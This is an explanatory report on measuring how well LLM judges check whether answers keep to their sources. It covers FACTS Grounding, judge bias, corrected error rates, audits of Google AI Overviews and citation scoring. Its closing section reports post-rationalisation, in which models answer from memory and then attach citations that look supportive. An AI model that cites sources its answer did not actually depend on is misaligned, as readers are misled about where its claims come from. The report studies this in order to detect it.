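Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark is a prominent test of whether models keep to a document, and its published validation data show how much the results depend on the judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 tasks. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a user request, and an instruction to answer from that document alone. The model does no searching, so the benchmark covers only the last step of an agent's work.

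Scoring has two phases. First, LLM judges decide whether the answer meets the request. This stops models from scoring well with safe but empty answers, such as a reply that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. Then the judges decide whether the document supports the whole answer. An answer with even one unsupported claim fails, so the answer about Alder and Birch would score zero instead of 0.40. The judges ignore statements that need no support, such as greetings.

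The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. An answer failed the first phase only if all three judged it unhelpful. In the second phase, each judge's pass rate became a score, and the final result was the average of the three scores. Failing the unhelpful answers lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge on about 400 human-labelled answers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, did the same for version 2 with 320 answers. The table shows the judges they chose and two combinations they rejected. The sensitivities for version 2 were calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy in the paper.

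| Judge | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 55% | 89% |
| Version 1: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 44% | 95% |
| Version 1: GPT-4o | 80.5% | 68% | 83% |
| Rejected for version 1: GPT-4o, another prompt | 83.7% | 2% | 99% |
| Version 2: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | 49% | 83% |
| Version 2: GPT-5 | 71.6% | 68% | 73% |
| Rejected for version 2: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9% | 15% | 99% |

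Raw agreement with people would have been a bad way to choose judges, because a judge can score well on it while missing most ungrounded answers. With the rejected prompt, GPT-4o agreed with people 84% of the time but accepted 61 of the 62 ungrounded answers as grounded. In the test for version 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw agreement but caught only 10 of 68 ungrounded answers. Both teams used macro-F1 instead, which gives the rare ungrounded answers as much weight as the common grounded ones.

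Version 2 kept the tasks but revised the prompt and replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The revised prompt led GPT-5 to catch 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers instead of 19, but also to wrongly reject 69 of the 252 grounded answers instead of 18.

Cheng and colleagues published scores in December 2025 that predate today's leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. The best score in version 1 was 83.6%, but scores from the two versions are not comparable because the judges are now stricter.

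The new judges may be too strict for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of grounded answers and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If those rates hold for other answers, a model whose answers were all supported would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, which therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers contain something unsupported. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, but it is doubtful where models are only a point or two apart.

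### Showing the judge earlier mistakes

Tamber and colleagues improved their judge without changing the model. Their method, FaithJudge, uses FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, all written by different language models. People had marked the faulty passages in every summary, linked them to the relevant part of the article, and given each a label:

- "unwanted", if the passage contradicts the article or has no support
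- "benign", if the article does not contain the information but general knowledge supports it
- "questionable", if the case is unclear

To judge one summary, the model receives the article and the nine other summaries of it, with all their annotations. These annotations show which details other models got wrong and how strictly people judged the summaries.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, adding the examples raised balanced accuracy from at most 68.8% to 84.0%. With them, the judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that people called unwanted (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of the 203 they found consistent (87% specificity), which gives a kappa of about 0.64. The examples mainly raised sensitivity, since without them the judge missed many errors that people had noticed.

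These articles were deliberately hard, since FaithBench selected ones on which automatic detectors disagreed. FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs annotated answers about the same source text. Collecting these is impractical for the open web but realistic for a dam register, where users repeatedly ask about the same few dams. Once an engineer had marked "Alder's seepage needs repair" as an overstatement in one answer, the judge could use that correction when checking the next answer about D1.

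The 84.0% figure excludes the benign and questionable summaries. Benign errors are like C4, the true construction date that is not in the register. FaithJudge wrongly passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries (about 60%), compared with 19% of the unwanted ones. This suggests that the judge used information from its training to accept claims that the article did not support. A team that wants to catch claims like C4 should test for them separately.

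### Medicine, web search and engineering

Judges need separate tests in specialist fields, where the records use technical language and a wrong verdict can do more harm. In medicine, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and has a language model check each one against the web pages that the answer cites. The model's verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. A judge that passed every statement would therefore have agreed with the doctors far less often, so 88% agreement is stronger evidence that the judge is reliable than it would be in Rehman and colleagues' study.

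Agreement was lower in a large comparison at TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on 45 sets of answers to 36 topics. Both labelled support as full, partial or none. GPT-4o's label matched the assessors' 56% of the time when they worked from scratch, and 72% of the time when they started from GPT-4o's label and corrected it.

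Agreement probably rose because people who see a suggested label tend to leave it alone, whether it is right or wrong, and not because the corrected labels were better. People who label claims to test a verifier should therefore not see its verdicts first. But the labels made from scratch were sometimes wrong too. When another person independently judged a sample of the disagreements, that person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessor, so some of a judge's apparent errors are errors in the human labels.

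There is less evidence from engineering than there appears to be. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents a "human-aligned" evaluation system for military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. Bridge engineering is about the closest topic to dams in this literature. The system has two judge prompts of its own. One scores how well an answer matches a reference answer, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. The other is used to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question, and the best model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.75 with human labels.

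None of those human labels came from the three fields. The first set contains ratings of how similar two sentences are, using headlines, image captions and forum posts, and the second comes from a general reading test. Neither set measures support for a claim. Gao and colleagues measure that with the existing Ragas score, which they did not test against human judgments. The results show that the prompts work on general text, but an engineer would still have to label some claims about bridges.

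### Leniency, self-preference and length

The FACTS tests give good evidence of *leniency*, the tendency to pass claims that people would reject. Each of the chosen judges passed between a third and slightly more than half of the ungrounded answers. Judges can also be stricter than people. Rehman and colleagues' judge gave answers on the anatomy textbook an average faithfulness of 0.83, while people gave them 0.92. GPT-5 also rejected more than a quarter of the grounded answers in the FACTS test. The prompt can matter more than the model. GPT-4o passed between 18% and 98% of the ungrounded answers, depending on which of the seven prompts for version 1 it was given.

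A judge's strictness can also change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that LLM judges grading essays differed greatly in strictness, and that providers changed judges without announcing it and withdrew some during the study. The usual agreement statistics revealed none of this. In another study, on questions that a database only partly answers, changing the judge erased a difference between models. It is therefore worth regularly running the verifier on a fixed set of labelled claims, so that a change in the verifier isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

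*Self-preference* means that a judge favours text written by itself or by a model from the same family. It is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge, using four families of open models and 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support on average, while the other three judges also favoured them, with 54.4%, so the family preference was 7.6 points. All four families showed a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce it.

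Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies mistook confusion for self-preference. Many of them counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. So Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the votes changed.

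On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B had voted for its own wrong answers 31% of the time, but it was even more likely to vote for another model's wrong answers. Some bias remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points on the same problems, although that figure is based on only 20 cases.

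Both papers use a control, and both find a real effect that is much smaller than in the older figures. Awuni and colleagues suggest that part of the effect arises because text from a judge's own model family is more predictable to that judge. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

Neither paper tested support for claims. Jacovi and colleagues did, and found that models rated their own outputs about 3% higher than other models' outputs, but they didn't control for quality. Google and OpenAI models have the four highest scores in version 2 of FACTS Grounding, and those companies also supply the judges. But self-preference can't explain much of the ranking, because OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 came well below Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

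An easy precaution is to choose a verifier from a different model family than the agent. This may also help with claims like C4. A verifier with similar training to the agent is likely to have learned the same construction date, and so to miss that it appears without a source.

The evidence on length is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between answer length and the verdicts of any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports strong preferences for longer answers in some of the same models: +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers (−0.12).

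The methods explain at least part of the difference. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length. *Judging the Judges* paired each answer with an expanded version of itself, which tests more directly whether extra words affect a judge's choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also used padding and found that it affected even stronger judges, though less than weaker ones. Length bias therefore still exists in some current judges, but it matters mostly for votes between two answers, because a verifier that checks one claim at a time doesn't compare a longer answer with a shorter one.

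Adding more judges may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes gained little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A vote can't correct an error that every judge makes, such as overlooking a missing "may". In Tamber and colleagues' tests, a panel of four that included o3-mini did worse (80.2%) than o3-mini alone (84.0%).

### Why a dropped "may" is hard to catch

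C3, which leaves out the inspector's "may", is harder to reject than an invented claim, such as "Alder was built in 1926". To reject the invented claim, a verifier only has to check that the retrieved records give no year of construction. D1, D2 and D3 have nothing in common with that claim except the dam's name.

For C3, the same search returns D1, and the only error is a word missing from the claim. The verifier has to notice that under D1 an engineer could look at the seepage and decide that it can wait, which C3 rules out. A classifier may well give C3 a high score because so many of the words match, and a threshold low enough to pass accurate paraphrases may pass C3 too.

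The human labels are also less reliable here. Nobody would say that the register supports 1926, but some careful readers would accept C3 as a fair summary of an inspector's cautious wording. FaithBench's "questionable" category contains such unclear cases, and FaithJudge flagged 38 of those 67 summaries and passed 29, which is close to an even split. When people disagree about the right label, it isn't clear which verdict the judge should have given.

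Written instructions can settle part of this. A team could decide that any claim stronger than its record is unsupported, and give its annotators and its judge the same examples, such as changing "may" to "will" or "some" to "all", or leaving out "at the time of inspection". The judge should also have to quote the words that support each claim, and one of the FACTS prompts requires a quotation that fully supports the sentence. Quoting D1's note next to C3 makes the missing "may" much easier to see.

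The team should then measure sensitivity separately for each kind of error. It can take 50 hedged notes from the register, write a faithful claim and an overstated one for each, and add 50 claims with invented details. Suppose the verifier catches 48 of the inventions and 20 of the overstatements. Its overall sensitivity is 68%, even though it misses 30 of the 50 overstatements. Overstatements may be the more dangerous errors for a dam, because an engineer who reads "needs repair" in an answer has no reason to check what the inspector wrote.

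## Estimating an error rate with an imperfect verifier

A team can correct the error rate it measures with a verifier if it knows the verifier's sensitivity and specificity. For example, verifiers A and B checked 100 claims about dams, of which people had judged 10 unsupported. A rejected 2 claims and B rejected 17. Without this correction, a team using A would report an error rate of 2% and a team using B would report 17%, although the true rate is 10%.

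The claims that a verifier rejects include unsupported claims that it catches and supported claims that it rejects by mistake. The observed share of unsupported claims is therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For B, this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

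With B's figures, the result is 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula also estimates the share of supported claims if you swap sensitivity and specificity.

The direction of the bias depends on the agent's true error rate. Lee and colleagues derive the rate at which a verifier's two kinds of mistake cancel out, which is 33% for B. Below that rate, B's false rejections outnumber its misses, so the agent looks worse than it is, while above it the agent looks better than it is. B also understates improvements, so if a new version of the agent lowers the true error rate by ten points, the rate measured with B falls by only seven points.

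### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. When J is small, the division magnifies every error in the other numbers. J is 0.70 for B but only 0.09 for A. If A rejected 3% of a new batch of claims instead of 2%, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected rate would rise from 10% to 21%. If it rejected 1%, the corrected rate would be negative. When J is zero, a verifier rejects supported and unsupported claims equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

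Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends publishing J with a confidence interval and, when J is low, making weaker claims rather than picking the formula that gives the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses bounds on the judge's error rates, which can help when there are few human labels, provided the bounds are correct.

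The correction also assumes that the verifier makes mistakes on new claims as often as it did on the labelled ones. This can fail even if the verifier never changes. The verifier described earlier caught 20 of 50 overstated claims and 48 of 50 invented ones, for a sensitivity of 68%. If 90% of an agent's errors are overstatements, the verifier's sensitivity on that agent's answers is only about 46%, and a correction based on 68% will underestimate the agent's error rate.

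### An audit of health answers

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the formula in *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of Google's AI Overviews. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and got 3,474 usable overviews containing 24,060 statements. They could check 12,175 of these against their cited pages. Another 20.8% of the statements were factual but uncited. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements that cited a page the team could not retrieve and that no readable page supported.

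HallOumi, Oumi's classifier, found 47.1% of the 12,175 statements supported. Two people then coded 100 statements by hand, each taking a different set:

| Human label | Statements | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 67 | 51 | 16 |
| Unsupported | 33 | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi agreed with the coders on 81 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the coders saw support where it did not. It caught 30 of the 33 unsupported statements, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and passed 51 of the 67 supported ones, a specificity of 76.1%. (Agnoli and colleagues' paper has the two names the other way round.) The observed error rate was 52.9%, which gives

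(0.529 + 0.761 − 1) / (0.909 + 0.761 − 1) = 0.290 / 0.670 = 43.3%

The corrected share of supported statements is therefore 56.7%.

The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, which is very wide for a study of 12,175 statements. According to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, about 98% of the uncertainty comes from the 100 hand-coded statements, so running HallOumi on another 12,000 statements would hardly narrow the interval. Coding 400 statements by hand instead of 100 would roughly halve it.

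Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and an overview's score was unrelated to its share of supported statements (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, about the same as those with citations (39.2%). Noise in both measures weakens any correlation between them, but with nearly 3,000 overviews a strong relationship would probably still have appeared. This may be because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, writes mostly from what it learned in training and finds matching pages afterwards, though the audit could not test that explanation. The results give readers no reason to treat well-supported overviews as better medical advice.

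### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* also corrects machine verdicts with a small human-labelled sample, but doesn't need the verifier's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the verifier's support rate on all the claims and adds the human support rate on the labelled sample minus the verifier's rate on that sample. In the health audit, HallOumi found support for 47.1% of all the statements. Among the hand-coded statements, it found support for 54% and people found support for 67%, so the estimate is 47.1% + (67% − 54%) = 60.1%.

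*ARES* (2023) applied this method to retrieval-augmented generation. It trains small judges on synthetic questions and answers, so a team needs human labels only for the correction.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the machine verdicts count:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (machine rate overall − machine rate in sample)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is the same as the simpler method when λ is 1. The best value depends on how closely the verifier's verdicts track the human ones, and is about 0.6 for the audit. The table compares the estimates. The intervals in its last three rows are calculated as if the 100 statements were a random sample.

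| Method | Statements supported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HallOumi alone | 47.1% | 46% to 48% |
| Correction formula | 56.7% | 45% to 69% |
| Human labels alone | 67.0% | 58% to 76% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60.1% | 52% to 68% |
| PPI++ | 62.9% | 56% to 70% |

Using HallOumi alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes, and the estimate is lower than all the others. The correction formula gives the widest interval, wider even than using the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula when the labelled sample is random and there are many machine verdicts.

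Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled claims to be a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if those claims have a different support rate from the rest, while the correction formula stays accurate as long as the verifier's error rates are the same in both groups. This may matter in the health audit, because HallOumi passed 54% of the hand-coded statements but only 47.1% overall. The difference could be due to chance or to an easier sample. A team checking its own agent can avoid the problem by labelling claims drawn at random from recent answers, and PPI++ is then the better choice. The correction formula suits a test set that someone has deliberately filled with unsupported claims.

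Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction formula gives a better estimate than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. If a verifier is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, it must be right at least 85% of the time before the formula can ever be better. Even at 90%, the formula is better only when the true support rate is between about 17% and 83%, and many agents score above that range.

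### Why another audit found far fewer errors

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) reached a much lower figure in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, extracted 98,020 claims from the overviews, and found 11.0% unsupported. For 4.1% of the claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for 7.0%, no cited page addressed the claim.

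| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health questions, 44 words long on average | Trending searches, about half on sports |
| Unit | Paragraph or bullet point | Single fact |
| Pages checked | Those cited for the statement | All those cited in the overview |
| Verifier | HallOumi | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Unreadable pages | Unsupported statements that cite one are set aside | Social media pages skipped, claims still counted |
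| Unsupported, raw | 52.9% | 11.0% |
| Unsupported, corrected | 43.3% | No correction |

The subject alone can't explain the gap, because health had the highest support rate of the 19 categories in the trending searches, at 94.8% of claims (from only 74 overviews). Question difficulty probably explains some of it. Agnoli and colleagues point out that HallOumi had found 67% of statements supported in Oumi's earlier audit, 20 points more than on their health questions. But within their own audit, support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

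The unit being judged could matter just as much. If 89% of single facts are supported, only about 70% of three-fact sentences would be fully supported. HallOumi judges whole sentences, so it may reject a sentence for one unsupported fact. But Agnoli and colleagues pass a paragraph if at least half its factual sentences pass, which hides some errors that Xu and colleagues would count.

Xu and colleagues were also more lenient about which page supports a claim. If an overview cites two pages and attaches the wrong one to a true statement, the statement can fail the health audit but pass theirs.

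The verifiers' errors account for part of the gap. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness narrows it from 42 points to 32. Xu and colleagues checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and people agreed with 98. Grok had passed only 40 of the 100 claims, and both disagreements were among those 40. If both claims were unsupported, and the same share (5%) of all passed claims were too, the overall error rate would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. Because the sample is small, the share of wrong passes could plausibly be as high as 17%, which would put the error rate near 26%.

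Unreadable pages probably make the true gap larger. Xu and colleagues did not retrieve pages from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so claims supported only there counted as errors. They calculate that the error rate could be as low as 5.3% if those pages supported every such claim. Weather forecasts also caused false errors because the pages had changed by the time the crawler saved them. Agnoli and colleagues instead set aside 2,618 statements that might have had support on an unreadable page. Counting them all as unsupported would lower HallOumi's raw support rate to 38.8%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56.5%.

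The two audits' results most likely differ because they used different questions, units and pages. Chance is not a good explanation, since even the lowest end of the corrected interval leaves 31% of the health statements unsupported. Neither audit shows how much each difference contributes, but both teams have released their data, so others could find out by running both procedures on the same overviews.

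### Counting questions instead of claims

Claims from the same answer tend to pass or fail together. For example, if the agent misreads which dam a question is about, every claim in its answer may be wrong. Suppose a team checks five claims from each of 100 answers, and 90% of the 500 claims pass. If the claims were independent, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, would be 1.3 percentage points. If all five claims in each answer had the same result, the team would have only 100 independent observations, and the standard error would be 3.0 points.

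Ordinary standard errors can be too small when questions are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared them with *clustered* standard errors, which account for related questions. The clustered error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

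A team should sample questions rather than claims. With 500 human labels, checking one claim from each of 500 answers will usually give a more precise estimate than checking every claim from 100 answers. The exception is a score that depends on whole answers, such as the share of answers with no unsupported claims.

The *bootstrap* is a simple way to get an interval that respects this grouping:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
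2. Keep every claim from each drawn question together, and calculate the observed error rate.
3. Resample the human-labelled claims in the same way, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity.
4. Put these figures into the correction formula.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Several wordings of one question also belong in the same group, so *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula gives the same answer. But a corrected rate combines several estimates, and step 3 is the easiest way to include the uncertainty from the human labels.

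### Comparing two agents

Two agents being compared should answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for both. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each question, then averaging the differences, removes much of the variation caused by the questions.

Suppose two agents answer the same 200 questions about dams and score 84% and 88% for faithfulness, each with a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. Treating the scores as unrelated samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of −1.9 to 9.9 points, so the agents might be equally good. If their scores correlate at 0.6 across questions, the paired interval is 0.3 to 7.7 points, and the second agent is probably better.

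An agent can also give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where pairing alone left a standard error of about 4 points and averaging repeated answers lowered it to between 1 and 2.

Pairing doesn't remove the bias from a verifier whose error rates differ between the agents. Fiedler showed this with two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

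| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse and gave the wrong winner with apparent confidence. Using separate rates for each model avoided that mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval missed the true difference. These verdicts were about correctness, but a verifier of support could fail in the same way. If one agent tends to overstate its sources and the other to invent details, a verifier that misses overstatements will favour the first, so both agents' answers need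 human labels.

### When almost every answer gets full marks

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a system that answers questions from about 240,000 articles in the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three people rated 100 answers from 1 to 5. Hussain and Nielbo measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle several raters and graded scales.

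| Quality | Average rating | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Quality of the retrieved articles | 4.21 | 0.60 |

An alpha of 0.01 usually means that raters agree no more than chance would predict. Hussain and Nielbo attribute it to a *ceiling effect*, in which nearly every rating is at the top of the scale. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. When almost every rating is a 5, the expected disagreement is tiny, so a few differences are enough to reduce alpha to zero. For example, two people might rate 100 answers, each giving a 4 to five of them and a 5 to the rest. If no answer gets a 4 from both, they agree on 90 of the 100, but alpha is about −0.05.

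If the two raters had marked down the same five answers, alpha would have been 1, so Hussain and Nielbo overstate the problem when they say that even perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha near zero. The low alpha doesn't show that the raters were careless, but it does mean that they provided little agreed evidence about which answers were unfaithful. Faithfulness scores also didn't separate the five retrieval methods in the study. An LLM judge gave the methods average scores between 4.76 and 4.87 on the questions they answered, even though the share of questions for which they found any articles ranged from 63% to 86%.

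A random sample from such a system contains too few errors to measure a verifier's sensitivity. Scoring individual claims helps, because a score of 5 for a whole answer can hide a small unsupported detail. It also helps to label rejected claims more often than passed ones, as Xu and colleagues did, and then weight the results. Suppose a verifier rejects 400 of 10,000 claims about dams. People check 200 of the rejected claims and find 120 unsupported (60%), then check 300 of the passed claims and find 3 unsupported (1%). The estimated error rate is 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 3.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed claims, since 3 errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Any further labels should therefore go to passed claims.

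## Checking citations and what the answer depended on

The scores so far compare each claim with all the retrieved records or with the whole database. A user who doubts a claim will usually open only the record that the answer cites for it. If the citation points to the wrong record, the user can't confirm the claim, even if the agent also fetched the right one. Citations therefore need scores of their own, and Liu and colleagues define two:

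- *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement.

Suppose the agent attached these citations to its five claims about the dams:

| Claim | Cited record | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Alder fair in May 2024 | D1 | Fully |
| C2: Alder satisfactory in 2021 | D1 | No (D2 does) |
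| C3: seepage needs repair | D1 | Partly |
| C4: Alder dates from 1962 | None | |
| C5: Birch the only poor rating | D3 | Partly |

Only C1 has a citation that fully supports it, so recall is 1/5, or 0.20. Precision is 1/4, or 0.25, because C4 has no citation. Faithfulness under strict support was higher than recall, at 0.40, only because C2 matches D2 but cites D1. Correcting that citation would raise recall to 0.40 and precision to 0.50.

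An agent can easily raise one of these scores without improving the other. If it cited D1, D2 and D3 after every claim, recall would rise to 0.40 but precision would fall to 2/15, or 0.13. If its only citation were D1 for C1, precision would be 1.00 but recall would still be 0.20. When Liu and colleagues audited four search engines in early 2023, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%.

A citation that only partly supports a claim usually doesn't count, as with C3 and C5. But some claims need several records. For example, "Alder's rating fell between 2021 and 2024" needs both D1 and D2. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation if the citations together fully support the statement and no single one does, so D1 and D2 both count. However, if the agent also cited an annual summary that reports the decline outright, D1 and D2 would stop counting and precision would fall from 2/2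 to 1/3, even though the reader would be better off.

Recall gives every statement equal weight, but readers care more about some citations than others. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had 402 people choose which of two Wikipedia sentences should get a citation. People most often wanted one for medical content. They chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the model Mistral Small and 61.6% for GPT-5. Ratings and dates matter most in a dam register, so it would make sense to report recall for those claims separately.

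### Automatic citation checks

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both scores in a benchmark called ALCE. Its verifier is an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters. To measure recall, ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence, and the classifier checks whether the combined text entails the sentence. To measure precision, ALCE looks for irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support the sentence without it. If the citations together don't support a sentence, they all score zero for precision.

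This rule works for the claim that Alder's rating fell, because removing either D1 or D2 leaves it unsupported. But it fails if the register contains two copies of D2 and the agent cites D1 and both copies. Removing either copy leaves the claim supported, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant and precision is 1/3, even though the claim needs one of them. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related fault, in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its two claims. ALCE treats the second citation as redundant, although it is reasonable. Splitting the sentence into claims before checking the citations avoids this second fault.

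The verifier also needs to read the original record. Some systems shorten records before the model sees them, and a citation may match the shortened text but not the original. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) measured a precision of 0.86 against one system's summaries but only 0.12 against the source text. Both figures rely on an entailment classifier that Mody did not check against human labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

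### Citations attached after the fact

A cited passage can support a claim even if the agent didn't use that passage to write the claim. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as when ChatGPT had five passages to read (40.4%). But their citation recall was much lower, at 26.7% compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages.

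In that experiment the method was detectable from its poor citations, but better matching could hide it. If the agent remembered Alder's fair rating from training and then attached D1, the result would look exactly like an answer that came from D1, with the same recall and precision.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require three things of a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved (which a trace can confirm), it must support the statement, and it must have causally affected the statement. Since "faithfulness" usually refers to support, *dependence* is a clearer name for the causal condition. They call answering first and finding a source afterwards *post-rationalisation*.

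They looked for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers, using questions that people had typed into Google:

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. Wallat and colleagues copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

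It did so 12% of the time when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and counted every case. When they added four words to a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% of the time on web text. The earlier 57% result would still be about 36% to 40% if counted over all cases, so the counting method explains only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences between the models and their citation formats.

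Khan and Bhuyan also added a control in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited these passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them, so the high rate with the planted words is not enough to show widespread post-rationalisation.

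Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. None cited more reliably than the original model, and one was slightly worse on web text. All three worked from fixed passages in this test, so they might behave differently when they do their own searching.

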